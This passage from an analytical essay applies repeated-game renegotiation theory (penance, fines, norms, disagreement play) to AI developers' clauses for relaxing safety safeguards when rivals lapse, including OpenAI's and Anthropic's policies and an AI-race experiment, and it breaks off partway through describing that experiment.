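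Suppose first that the firms choose quantities, and that firm 1's punishment is to sell nothing while firm 2 serves the market. If firm 2 sells 1 unit, it earns the entire monopoly profit, but firm 1 could resist by selling half a unit and earn 1/4. The punishment therefore doesn't deter a firm whose normal profit is below 1/4. Firm 2 can make resistance less attractive by selling more, but that lowers the price and its own profit. If it sells 4/3 units, it earns 8/9, and firm 1 can earn at most 1/9 by resisting. So if the firms normally split the monopoly profit 1/9 to 8/9, the conditions only just hold, and any smaller share for firm 1 would require a punishment that firm 2 would rather call off. Each firm must therefore get more than 1/9. Under the strong test, patient firms need more than 1/4 each, because then the punisher can sell the monopoly quantity and still earn the entire monopoly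 profit.

When the firms compete on price, all customers go to the cheaper one. If firm 2 punishes by charging a fixed price, firm 1 can charge slightly less and take nearly all the profit firm 2 was counting on. Firm 2 has to randomise its price so that firm 1 can't be sure of undercutting it. This is expensive, so each firm needs about 0.318 of the monopoly profit, nearly three times as much as under quantity competition. This figure assumes that a firm can undercut by as little as it likes. *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies* (Andersson and Wengström, 2007) shows that if prices move in discrete steps, the weak test eliminates no relevant outcome.

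*Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proves that a collapse like the one in stone-scissors-paper is rare. So some form of cooperation, though perhaps not full restraint, would probably survive if the model of the AI race were somewhat wrong.

How well penance works therefore depends on what the offender can get by resisting. An AI developer that refuses to restore its safeguards cancels its rival's competitive advantage, just as a firm does by matching a price cut. Its payoff of −1.6 comes entirely from the harm caused by both developers relaxing their safeguards. A developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated, and so estimates its own stake in the harm at close to zero, would lose almost nothing by refusing. Penance would barely work on such a developer, which may be the kind that lapses.

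### No more patience than permanent punishment

Eric van Damme showed in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986) that requiring renegotiation-proofness eliminates no subgame-perfect outcome if the players are sufficiently patient, because they can use punishments that the punisher always profits from. This refuted a conjecture by Farrell, in notes he circulated in 1983, that renegotiation would leave only constant cheating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A review of van Damme's paper, published under the same title in 1989, calls the conjecture "spectacularly wrong".

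Farrell and Maskin accept the correction and add that cooperation survives renegotiation at exactly the same discount factors that make it subgame-perfect, so penance requires no more patience than the threat to cheat forever. They regard this as atypical. It happens because a player in the prisoner's dilemma can hold the offender to the lowest payoff that can be forced on them while earning more than any cooperative outcome would give.

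With a relaxation of 0.4, penance in the developers' game looks like this:

| Period | Lapsed developer | Wronged developer | Lapsed developer's payoff | Wronged developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: lapse | relaxes by 0.4 | keeps full safeguards | +0.8 | −2.4 |
| 2: penance | restores full safeguards | relaxes by 0.4 | −2.4 | +0.8 |
| 3 onwards: mutual restraint | keeps full safeguards | restores full safeguards | 0 | 0 |

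A developer that lapses gains 0.8 and loses 2.4 one period later, for a total of 0.8 − 2.4δ. This is zero or less if δ is at least 1/3.

In period 2, the lapsed developer could refuse to restore its safeguards. Both developers would then be relaxed, and it would get −1.6 that period instead of −2.4. But it would still have to do its penance in the next period, so refusing once would give it −1.6 − 2.4δ in total, compared with −2.4 for complying. Complying is therefore at least as good if δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as before. The thresholds match because in both cases relaxing raises a developer's payoff by 0.8, whatever its rival does, and lowers it by 2.4 one period later.

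The wronged developer has no reason to restore its safeguards in period 2, since doing so would lose it 0.8. It might be tempted to keep them relaxed in period 3, but that would itself be a lapse, followed by penance, so the same calculation, 0.8 − 2.4δ, applies.

Permanent relaxation by both developers also required δ of at least 1/3, as van Damme's result predicts. At δ = 0.9, either punishment is enough to deter a lapse, but a lapse leaves the developer 13.6 worse off if permanent relaxation follows and only 1.36 worse off if one period of penance does.

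The plan passes the weak test because, at every point in it, switching to another part would make one of the developers worse off. If they can only choose between full safeguards and a relaxation of 0.4, it also passes the strong test, since no alternative would give both of them more. If they can choose intermediate levels, it fails the strong test. At δ = 0.9, both would do better if the wronged developer relaxed by 0.03 permanently instead of by 0.4 for one period. The wronged developer would gain about 1.2 in total instead of 0.8, and the lapsed developer would lose about 1.2 instead of 2.4, a loss that still outweighs the gain from a lapse. The developers could protect this arrangement against further lapses with short penances, so it would itself pass the weak test. Because harm grows with the square of the relaxation, a slight relaxation over a long time does less damage for the same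 competitive gain.

### What a penance clause would have to provide

A relaxation clause that threatened penance would need four provisions:

- The lapsed developer restores its full safeguards first.
- The wronged developer may stay relaxed, by an amount announced in advance, for one period, which might be one generation of models.
- The period counts only if the lapsed developer keeps its full safeguards throughout. Otherwise it starts again.
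- At the end the wronged developer restores its own safeguards, and if it doesn't, the others may treat this as a new lapse.

(With more than two developers, the clause would also have to settle which of the wronged ones may relax.)

The minimum penance in the example, one period, does not fully compensate the wronged developer. At δ = 0.9 that developer has lost 2.4 and gets back only 0.72 in today's terms. Full compensation would take four periods. A longer penance deters more strongly, but it also gives the lapsed developer more reason to refuse, because it delays the return to mutual restraint. In the model, a penance of T periods holds only if δ^T is at least 1/3, which allows up to ten periods at δ = 0.9 and only one at δ = 0.5.

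OpenAI's clause is nearly the reverse of this, because OpenAI has promised to remain more protective than the rival it responds to. Once the rival had restored its full safeguards, OpenAI would have to restore its own to keep that promise, so there could be no penance. The clause therefore allows OpenAI to relax only while its rival is also relaxed, and in that case, whatever OpenAI does, it is worse off than under mutual restraint. The clause forbids OpenAI to relax while the rival keeps full safeguards, the only case in which OpenAI could be better off than under mutual restraint.

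To threaten penance, OpenAI would have to announce that for a while it might be less careful than a rival that had just restored its safeguards. This would be hard to defend in public. Unless the relaxation were small, it would also conflict with OpenAI's commitment not to make an adjustment that meaningfully raises the overall risk of severe harm.

The first provision assumes that a lapsed developer can restore its safeguards. It can put access limits and monitoring back on a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights it has published or somebody has stolen. In that case it could only do penance with its next model, and the harm from the earlier model would continue in the meantime.

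### Why a lapsed developer would accept penance

During penance, the lapsed developer must keep full safeguards while its rival takes its customers. It has just cut corners, so it might refuse. The usual answer is that refusing restarts the penance. At δ = 0.9, the developer loses 2.4 by complying, 3.76 by refusing once and then complying, and 16 by refusing forever.

This works only if the lapsed developer believes that the wronged developer will keep insisting, but the wronged developer also gets −1.6 in each period of refusal. If it expects one period of refusal followed by compliance, insisting gives it −1.6 + 0.8δ, or −0.88 at δ = 0.9, whereas forgiving the lapse at once gives it 0. If it is unsure whether the lapsed developer will comply, it gains 0.8 from compliance and loses 1.6 from refusal, so it needs to be at least two-thirds confident of compliance before insisting is worthwhile.

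Each developer's behaviour therefore depends on what it expects of the other. The lapsed developer complies because it expects its rival to insist, and the rival insists because it expects compliance. But if both expected the lapsed developer to hold out and the rival to give in, they would do that instead. Farrell and Maskin's test does not determine which expectations the developers will hold, because it takes the plan's expectations as given. If the developers have never agreed who yields after a lapse, they have little reason to expect the same thing.

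In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, the economists Sandeep Baliga and Robert Evans (2000) consider the related worry that a punishment can leave the two players with such unequal prospects that the offender refuses it as unfair, even if refusing makes the offender worse off. They reply that the offender still does better by submitting, and that it's not clear why the inequality should be unfair when it arose only because the offender broke an agreement it had entered voluntarily.

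That reply is much less convincing if the developers disagree about whether there was a lapse. A developer may honestly think that its safeguards were comparable to everyone else's, or its rival may have misread the evidence. Baliga and Evans assume that the players see everything, so punishments almost never occur. They concede that with a little noise, players might prefer a less efficient plan that needs no punishment. This concession probably applies to AI developers, whose safeguards are hard to observe from outside.

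### Payments in place of relaxation

Penance follows one period of relaxed safeguards with another. This compensates the wronged developer but exposes the public, which had no part in the lapse, to the danger a second time. If the lapsed developer could pay the wronged one instead, that might deter lapses just as well without a further relaxation of safeguards.

Baliga and Evans study games in which each player receives some wealth every period and can give part of it to the other. Penance works because the wronged player gains from it and has no reason to waive it, and the same is true of a fine. But a fine must be backed by a punishment for not paying, and the only one available in the developers' game is relaxation. If the wronged developer kept its full safeguards whatever happened, the lapsed developer could refuse to pay, relax again and earn 0.8 in every period.

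The order of events within a period therefore matters. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) analyses games in which the players choose their actions and can then transfer money before the next period's actions. Suppose the developers do the same, and a lapsed developer must pay 2.4 before they next choose their safeguards. If it pays, both keep full safeguards. If it doesn't, ordinary penance follows. Paying leaves the lapsed developer exactly as badly off as penance would, so it has no reason to refuse, and a δ of at least 1/3 still deters the lapse. The wronged developer receives 2.4 instead of 0.8, which equals its loss from the lapse, apart from the delay.

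A smaller fine would be less credible. If the fine were 2, both developers would prefer it to penance, so after a refusal they would agree to let the lapsed developer pay 2 later, and it could keep postponing the payment. With a fine of 2.4, the lapsed developer gains nothing from such a deal.

Baliga and Evans want a plan that passes the strong test, which takes more than one fine. If the players returned to normal cooperation immediately after a single payment, the payment would have to grow without limit as they became more patient. Spreading the punishment over several periods doesn't help, because towards its end both players may prefer some other plan. In their solution, the offender pays a fine during one period of punishment. The players then cooperate again, but the offender hands over most of its share of the gains in every later period. Such a plan always exists if the players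 are patient and rich enough, whereas without transfers some games have no plan that passes the strong test.

The "rich enough" condition is demanding here. Baliga and Evans assume that the wealth each player has available in a period is more than three times the largest payoff, positive or negative, from the game itself. AI developers might transfer computing capacity as well as money, but if a lapse could decide who leads the industry, perhaps no developer could afford a fine that matched the stakes. Competition authorities would also want to know why one leading developer was making large payments to another.

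## The view that norms and procedure can keep mutually harmful threats credible

Penance and fines survive renegotiation because the wronged developer benefits from them. If both developers are supposed to relax safeguards after a lapse, neither benefits, and the threat fails Farrell and Maskin's weak test. Several economists disagree with this conclusion. They accept that both developers would prefer an amnesty, in which they drop the planned punishment and return to mutual restraint at once. But they argue that one developer has to propose the amnesty, the other has to accept it, and both have to trust it.

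Under the mild threat described earlier, for example, both developers respond to a lapse by relaxing their safeguards by 0.4 for one period, losing 1.6 each, and then restoring them.

### What would protect restraint after an amnesty

Suppose that after a lapse one developer proposes that both restore their safeguards now, and that both relax them for a period if anyone lapses again. If someone did lapse again, the developers would face the same situation and want the same amnesty. Pearce (1987), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, argues that players will not renegotiate to a plan that would itself later be open to the same renegotiation. The developers would therefore not agree to this amnesty, and they would carry out the punishment.

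When a plan contains a punishment that both players would call off, Farrell and Maskin reject the plan, whereas Pearce rejects the proposal to cancel the punishment. According to Farrell and Maskin, the loss from renegotiation under Pearce's rule vanishes as players become very patient.

But the rule blocks only an amnesty that relies on a threat the developers would want to drop again. They could instead agree to restore their safeguards now and to punish any further lapse with penance. The wronged developer wouldn't want to call penance off, so Pearce's objection doesn't apply, and both developers prefer this plan to relaxing together. His rule therefore keeps the mutually harmful threat credible in the developers' game only where penance is unavailable. Penance is unavailable under OpenAI's clause, because OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than its rival. OpenAI would have to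 rewrite the clause as part of any amnesty that relied on penance.

Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1989), in *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, consider games in which all players are in the same position and assume that this gives them equal bargaining power. A player can credibly object to a continuation if some other self-enforcing plan would never leave anyone with as little as the continuation gives that player, whatever had happened before. If every alternative would at some point treat somebody at least as badly, the player must accept the continuation.

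Applied to the developers' game at δ = 0.9, this test compares the following totals:

| Punishment after a lapse | Lowest total that either developer ever faces |
|---|---|
| Both relax by 0.4 permanently | −16 |
| Lapsed developer does one period of penance | −2.4 |
| Both relax by 0.4 for one period | −1.6 |

Permanent relaxation fails, as it does under the weak test. But a developer facing penance can also object, since relaxing together for one period never leaves anyone below −1.6. No other plan does better by this measure if the developers choose only between full safeguards and a relaxation of 0.4, and don't randomise. Whenever a plan requires either of them to relax, at least one faces a total of −1.6 or worse from then on. This test therefore reverses Farrell and Maskin's results for joint relaxation for one period, which now passes, and penance, which now fails. The published version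 of the paper (1993) proves that, under modest assumptions, plans that pass are strongly symmetric if players can see everything, meaning that the innocent and the guilty do the same thing after every lapse.

It is hard to see why the wronged developer would accept this. It would have to give up the 0.8 it would get from penance and lose 1.6, because the developer that broke the agreement claims equal treatment. Equal bargaining power is a natural assumption before anyone has broken the agreement, but perhaps not afterwards.

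An AI developer's reputation for following its stated procedures could help keep its threats to relax safeguards credible. If a developer waives its announced response to one lapse, rivals have less reason to believe the response it announces for the next. A developer known for doing what it announced would therefore damage a valuable reputation by agreeing to an amnesty. No developer appears to have publicly invoked a relaxation clause, so none has a reputation for following through on one.

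### An amnesty that either side can undo

In papers from 1988 and 1989 that Farrell and Maskin summarise, Peter DeMarzo and Geir Asheim assume that the original agreement keeps some force even after it is renegotiated. In DeMarzo's theory, an influential social norm supports the original plan, and any player can insist on returning to it at any time. An amnesty therefore works only if everyone benefits from it now and at every later point. DeMarzo finds that, in a certain class of two-player games, patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the other could force on it. In all games, they can sustain any such outcome that is also efficient, as mutual restraint is in the developers' game.

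Asheim's version explains why a player might refuse to be forgiven. Suppose one developer has lapsed and the norm now requires both to relax their safeguards for one period, but they agree to ignore the lapse.

1. One developer keeps its side of the amnesty and has full safeguards in place for the period.
2. The other only pretends to agree and relaxes by 0.4. It gains 0.8, and the developer that trusted it loses 2.4.
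3. The cheat then insists on the original norm. The norm required both to relax in that period, so the cheat has done nothing wrong and goes unpunished.

The developer that trusted the amnesty would have lost only 1.6 under the punishment. Since either developer could be cheated, neither restores its safeguards, and both relax them as planned. In other games, the punishment may require a different action from the one the cheat takes. Asheim's norm covers that case too, because neither player has done what the norm required when the cheating comes to light, and the norm does not punish simultaneous departures by both players.

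A published framework is the obvious candidate for such a norm because both sides can cite it after an amnesty goes wrong. OpenAI's framework is badly suited to the role because its clause gives OpenAI no excuse to relax its safeguards once the rival has fully restored its own. The rival can therefore accept an amnesty without much fear that OpenAI will exploit it and use the clause as an excuse, which makes reconciliation safer and the original threat less credible. Asheim's mechanism could work only if the framework entitled the wronged developer to relax its safeguards for a fixed period after a lapse, whatever the rival did in the meantime.

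Developers can also rewrite their own frameworks, as Anthropic has done and OpenAI has said it is doing. Unlike a company policy, DeMarzo's norm is enforceable by any player against the others. A shared industry standard that no single developer could amend would be closer to DeMarzo's norm.

In their theory, Farrell and Maskin assume that once players have agreed on a new plan, the old one "has no force", and that returning to it would again require everyone's consent. They offer no separate argument for this assumption, but it fits their general view that the past is sunk.

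A norm binds a developer only as long as it expects its rival to follow the norm. If both developers are confident that an amnesty after a lapse will hold, neither has a reason to carry out the original threat. But the amnesty depends on expectations in the same way, and one of the two has just shown that it will break an agreement when it benefits from doing so. The theory doesn't determine which expectations will prevail, though a public text that both companies have cited for years probably has some advantage over a private understanding reached in the week after the lapse.

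### Punishing the proposer

Farrell and Maskin and their critics disagree partly about the conversation in which the players renegotiate, which none of them models. Safronov and Strulovici (2017), in *From self-enforcing agreements to self-sustaining norms*, add this conversation to the game. At the end of a period, one player chosen at random may get the chance to propose a new plan, and the other accepts or refuses. The players carry out any plan that is accepted, so they cannot treat every proposal as meaningless.

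This leaves open what happens after a refusal. In a repeated game, what follows can depend on anything that has happened, including who made an offer and who turned it down, so the players need not go back to the planned punishment. The earlier paper *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* compares this with bribery. Both parties would gain from the bribe, but the person who refuses and exposes it may earn a reward, while the one who offered it gets into trouble.

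In the developers' game, penance by the proposer can serve as the reward for refusing:

| After a lapse | Developer that could propose | Other developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody proposes an amnesty, and both relax for one period | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| One proposes an amnesty, and the other accepts | 0 | 0 |
| One proposes an amnesty, the other refuses, and the proposer does penance | −2.4 | +0.8 |

The other developer refuses because it prefers a payoff of 0.8 to 0. The first developer foresees this and stays silent, because it prefers −1.6 to −2.4. Both relax their safeguards as planned, although they could talk freely and would both have preferred the amnesty.

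If one developer proposes that they first abolish the rule that rewards refusal, the same problem arises, because the other developer can again do better by refusing. Safronov and Strulovici suggest that a dictatorship can survive in the same way even when every citizen would prefer a rebellion, because if anyone proposes one, the others reject it and are rewarded for punishing the proposer.

How much this mechanism can protect depends on how far the players' interests conflict. In a pure coordination game, where one outcome is best for everybody, no one can gain by refusing to move to it, and the players always get there. In a prisoner's dilemma, renegotiation makes no difference to what patient players can sustain. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* gives the general rule. For patient players, a continuation can survive if it gives each of them, on average, more than two amounts:

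- what the player can secure without the other's cooperation;
- what the player gets in the outcome that the other likes best.

If the developers can only keep full safeguards or relax by 0.4, the first amount is −1.6 per period and the second is −2.4, and only the higher one matters. Permanent joint relaxation gives exactly −1.6, so it is borderline, and any milder continuation can survive. If the developers can also relax completely, a developer whose rival does so can secure −8.2 by relaxing by 0.4, so the second amount, −2.4, becomes the relevant one. Permanent relaxation by 0.4 on both sides then survives, although it fails the weak test at every discount factor. Permanent complete relaxation against the lapsed developer still doesn't survive.

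The mechanism is logically sound but adds little to the developers' game. It rewards a developer for refusing amnesty by making the developer that offered it do penance. If the developers trust penance to punish an offer of amnesty, they can use it to punish the lapse directly, without needing a threat that hurts both. The rule must also apply when the developer that did nothing wrong offers forgiveness. The lapsed developer is then supposed to refuse and spend a period taking the other's customers a second time. No company could defend such a rule to its own staff or to the public.

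A board or an outside auditor might be given the power to refuse renegotiation. Suppose that a developer that has relaxed its safeguards under its clause needs an auditor's consent to restore them fully ahead of schedule, and that the auditor would damage its own standing by waiving the published procedure. The two chief executives could then agree on an amnesty but could not carry it out on their own. But to refuse consent, the auditor would have to insist that the developer keep operating with weaker protection against severe harm, which an auditor appointed to look after safety would be very unlikely to do. OpenAI's internal reviews and the conditions in its clause restrict relaxation but do not delay a return to full safeguards, which is good for safety but makes the threat less credible.

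### What happens while there is no deal

Miller and Watson, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, object that the usual theory doesn't allow for talks to fail. Real negotiators often put up with expensive delays, and workers strike or firms lock them out during disputes. In Miller and Watson's model, the players negotiate at the start of every period and can pay each other money. If they agree, they choose whatever is best for them jointly and divide the gain according to their bargaining power. If they don't, no money changes hands, and for that period they follow a course of play fixed in advance, which may be bad for both.

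The threat then lies in the course of play that applies without an agreement. Suppose that after a lapse this is penance: as long as there is no deal, the lapsed developer keeps full safeguards and the wronged one relaxes. With equal bargaining power and δ = 0.9, Miller and Watson's construction gives these totals:

| | Lapsed developer | Wronged developer |
|---|---|---|
| This period without a deal | −2.4 | +0.8 |
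| Value today of next period's talks | −6.4 | +6.4 |
| Total without a deal | −8.8 | +7.2 |
| Total with an immediate deal | −8 | +8 |

Penance lowers the two developers' combined payoff by 1.6, so they agree at once to avoid it and split the savings equally. Both keep full safeguards, and the lapsed developer pays the wronged one the equivalent of 8. The talks are worth so much because the lapsed developer enters next period's negotiation in nearly as weak a position. The lapsed developer is forgiven only in exchange for this payment, so a lapse remains unattractive.

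The amount the wronged developer can extract depends on its bargaining power. In this example, it can extract 16 times its share of the total bargaining power, so it needs a share of about 6% to deter a lapse. At δ = 0.6, it needs a third. A small developer wronged by a market leader may not have that much. Miller and Watson report that the division of bargaining power can dramatically affect how well the players do in total.

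In this theory, a framework's terms for what happens during a dispute matter more than its terms for how the dispute ends. OpenAI's clause does poorly by this standard. In the earlier example, where the rival keeps its safeguards relaxed by 0.4 and OpenAI relaxes its own by 0.1 in response, the rival gains 0.35 and OpenAI loses 2.05 in every period without a deal. OpenAI would therefore be the side in a hurry to settle, and it might end up paying the rival to restore its safeguards.

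In Miller and Watson's model, the players always reach a deal, so the wasteful play never happens. Miller and Watson acknowledge that explaining real breakdowns would require something like overoptimism or private information. AI developers could easily have both, for example if they disagree about whether there was a lapse. Some of the threatened relaxation would then take place.

Miller and Watson's approach also conflicts with punishing whoever proposes an amnesty. According to Safronov and Strulovici, a key axiom of the later version of the theory is "no-fault disagreement", under which what follows a breakdown in talks does not depend on what caused it. The players therefore cannot reward a party for refusing an amnesty. For AI developers, this axiom seems more realistic than assuming that the proposer can be identified and punished. Their executives would discuss an amnesty in private,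 to the extent competition law allowed it, and each company could later give its own account of who had offered what.

### Agreeing in advance on a substitute for the punishment

Another approach is to keep the threat but find a less harmful way to carry it out. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in the players' instructions that makes nobody worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done, and sometimes makes somebody better off. For example, two countries that would go to war over a territory could tell their representatives to accept a lottery instead, with each country as likely to win the lottery as the war.

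*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* applies this to computer programs that play a game for their users and can read each other's code. Each renegotiating program contains a default way to play and works out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults. If the result is wasteful and both programs name the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement. Otherwise, including when the other program can't renegotiate, the program follows its default.

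In the paper's example, two assistants arrange a meeting. One insists on the first slot and the other on the second, so no meeting takes place and both users get a payoff of 0. If their programs both name the third slot as the improvement, each user gets 1, and neither program has to give up its demand in advance. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, players always do at least as well by submitting a program that can renegotiate.

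One of these assumptions is that players are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. This is reasonable in the meeting example, but less so for deterrence. Suppose a developer's default after a lapse is for both developers to relax safeguards for one period, but its program would replace this with an immediate return to mutual restraint. A rival that read the code would see that a lapse yields 0.8 with no later loss. Because the change makes both better off after a lapse, it makes a lapse more likely. The paper doesn't examine this problem because its players submit their programs simultaneously and play once. It leaves games with sequential moves to later work.

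The paper's second result doesn't help the developers either. It guarantees players who can renegotiate at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example that is 1, an improvement on 0. In the developers' game, one developer relaxing alone counts as efficient, because the other can't gain without making the first worse off. The guarantee is therefore only −2.4, below the −1.6 they get by racing each other.

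The idea can still be useful if the improvement leaves the lapsed developer with a large enough loss. At δ = 0.9, a loss of 0.89 in the next period is enough to deter a lapse. Both developers could keep full safeguards while the lapsed developer pays the wronged one 1.5. The lapsed developer would be slightly better off than under the default, the wronged developer would gain 1.5 instead of losing 1.6, and the public would avoid a second relaxation. In ordinary negotiations the lapsed developer could keep postponing the payment, but here a program applies the default automatically if the other side doesn't agree.

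AI developers lack that automatic default. A program relaxes the safeguards if its code requires it to, so the rival has no doubt that the threat is real. A company's leaders would have to decide to relax them at the time, when both companies would rather they didn't. Renegotiation programs therefore can't make a threat credible, though they can reduce the harm from one that already is.

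## The view that relaxing is self-protection, and the evidence on who gains

The developers describe relaxation as self-protection rather than punishment. In their account, a careful developer that keeps expensive safeguards while its rivals drop theirs falls behind and makes nobody safer, because the rivals' dangerous models exist anyway. It relaxes to stay competitive, and would do so even if nobody had published a relaxation clause. If the developers are right, the threat is credible without penance, norms or auditors.

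### The developers' case

Anthropic makes this argument most fully. According to Williams and Freund, its main justification for version 3.0 of its policy is that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. If Anthropic slowed down to build safeguards and the others didn't, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

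The argument doesn't cover every safeguard. Anthropic reports that, acting alone and "at reasonable costs", it introduced its current protections against chemical and biological misuse. It expects higher levels of protection to be different, and cites a report by the research institute RAND on protecting models from theft. RAND's top standard is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, and RAND says it is currently impossible to meet. A developer that had promised to stop until it met such a standard might have to stop for years.

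Stopping could still be worthwhile if it persuaded other companies or governments to act, but Anthropic thinks its evidence is too ambiguous to make a strong case to them. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, which didn't settle how high the risk is, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

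Williams and Freund add a reason about honesty. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

OpenAI's clause also makes more sense as self-protection than as deterrence. Its promises to stay more protective than the rival and not to add meaningfully to the danger weaken the clause as a punishment, but they suit a company that wants to limit its own losses without doing much damage. In the earlier example, OpenAI would still prefer mutual restraint, but as long as the rival stays relaxed by 0.4, OpenAI loses less by relaxing by 0.3 than by not relaxing (1.65 per period instead of 2.4).

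Another version of the argument is about protecting everyone else. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI, but adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### What self-protection can deter

In the model, a developer that relaxes by 0.4 is 0.8 better off for the period whether or not its rival has relaxed. Self-protection is therefore as good a reason to relax before the rival lapses as after. The rival could defend its own lapse in the same way.

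The argument is more convincing if falling behind costs a developer more than getting ahead would bring it. Suppose that a developer that trails by 0.4 still loses 1.6 in competition, but one that leads by 0.4 gains only 0.6. Some of the trailing developer's customers might go to a third company, for example, or it might lose the ability to do safety research that only a leading company can do. The harm stays as it was, at 0.8 for each developer that relaxes. A developer that can either keep full safeguards or relax by 0.4 then gets these payoffs per period:

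| | Rival keeps full safeguards | Rival relaxes by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps full safeguards** | 0 | −2.4 |
| **Developer relaxes by 0.4** | −0.2 | −1.6 |

This developer relaxes only if its rival does, so its threat is credible without further support. But if the rival has the same payoffs, the threat has hardly anything to deter, because the rival would lose 0.2 by relaxing first even if nobody responded. The rival would do so only by mistake or because it feared that this developer was about to relax.

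The threat is both credible and useful if the rival gains by leading while the careful developer mainly fears falling behind. Anthropic seems to see its situation roughly this way. This view would flatter any company, and outsiders can't easily check whether it is accurate.

Even then, self-protection gives a developer no reason to respond to a lapse that is already over. In the original game, a rival could relax for one period, gain 0.8 and restore its safeguards before anyone reacted. The careful developer would no longer need to protect itself, and the rival would keep its gain. A self-protective response therefore deters long lapses much better than short ones. Penance, by contrast, continues after the lapsed developer has restored its safeguards.

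On this view, the promise to restore safeguards is the doubtful one. In the original game, once the rival has returned to full safeguards, the developer that relaxed in self-protection gets 0.8 per period by staying relaxed and 0 by restoring its own. Only the prospect of another round of retaliation would make it restore them. With the payoffs in the table, it would willingly follow a rival that had restored first, but whichever developer restores first gets −2.4 instead of −1.6 until the other follows, so the two would have to restore together.

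A company that says it relaxes safeguards only because it must should therefore be able to say under what condition it would restore them. OpenAI's clause includes no such condition, so a rival could reasonably suspect that the relaxation would outlast its cause.

### The critics

Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 at first but later became more positive. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. They still have several objections, some of which apply to the self-protection argument in general.

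One concern is that other companies will use the change as an excuse. Many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and if Anthropic calls its old commitments unrealistic, they may weaken theirs too, especially promises to pause deployment. Anthropic at least added public reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals, but others could copy the weaker commitments without these additions.

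Williams and Freund also dispute that a company achieves nothing by holding back alone. They argue that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. They don't expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is unacceptably high and justifies the release anyway. Whether they are right depends on how persuasive a pause would be, and Anthropic's doubts about its evidence weaken their case. But a pause would itself be evidence, because a company that didn't believe in the danger would be unlikely to accept what it would lose by pausing.

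Their third objection accepts Anthropic's reasoning. If no company can be careful alone without falling behind, the remedy is regulation that binds all of them, and Anthropic seems to have done less to obtain it than that reasoning would justify. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, has said that sufficient regulation doesn't look likely. Even so, Anthropic could have committed to more measures that would do little harm to its competitive position, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability level.

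The most serious worry for deterrence is that developers could use each other as excuses. If every developer may relax whenever it judges its rivals less responsible than itself, each can cite the others, and nobody can say who lapsed first. As a partial check, if Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because its model would add little to the existing danger, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report explaining the decision. This makes the argument harder to use casually, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

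### A reward in place of a threat

Version 3.0 reverses the old clause and promises rivals a reward, since Anthropic will raise its future safeguards if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Suppose both developers have relaxed their safeguards by 0.4, so each gets −1.6 per period. If the rival restores its safeguards, it gets −2.4 for one period, and if Anthropic then follows, both get 0 from then on. The rival loses 0.8 once and gains 1.6 in every later period, which is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/3.

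Anthropic then has to keep its promise. If it stays relaxed instead, it gains 0.8 at the rival's expense, but the rival will relax again a period later and both will be back at −1.6. Anthropic also does better by keeping its promise if δ is at least 1/3.

This threshold is the same as for the threat of permanent relaxation, because in both cases a developer expects restraint to lead to restraint and relaxation to lead to relaxation. But a threat that works keeps full safeguards in place from the beginning, while a promise leaves everybody less safe until a developer raises its safeguards. And if all developers adopted the reversed policy, they could all comply with it while waiting indefinitely for one another to raise safeguards.

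Renegotiation is less of a problem for the promise than for the threat, at least initially. Two relaxed developers would both like to move to full safeguards, and the policy is meant to produce such a deal. The problem returns once they have reached mutual restraint, because a threat then has to sustain it. If the rival lapses, Anthropic is supposed to withdraw its extra safeguards. But both would lose if they then stayed relaxed, so both would rather overlook the lapse.

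The "clear lead" condition works differently, because it doesn't reward anyone for being careful. Anthropic would raise its safeguards when its lead was large enough, whatever its rivals did. If a rival caught up, Anthropic could hold off on stronger safeguards even if that rival was very careful.

### An experiment on falling behind

All of this assumes that people who see a rival take risks will take risks themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested this with 471 people recruited online. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Each participant played a company in a technological race against one other participant.

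As in the race described earlier, safe development moved a player forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5. In each round, the players earned 1 each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100, worth £2, and players who tied shared it.

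Unsafe development put only the winner at risk. A winner (or either player in a tie) could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of the player's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who always makes the same choice can expect the following payoffs, which follow from the paper's formulas:

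| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

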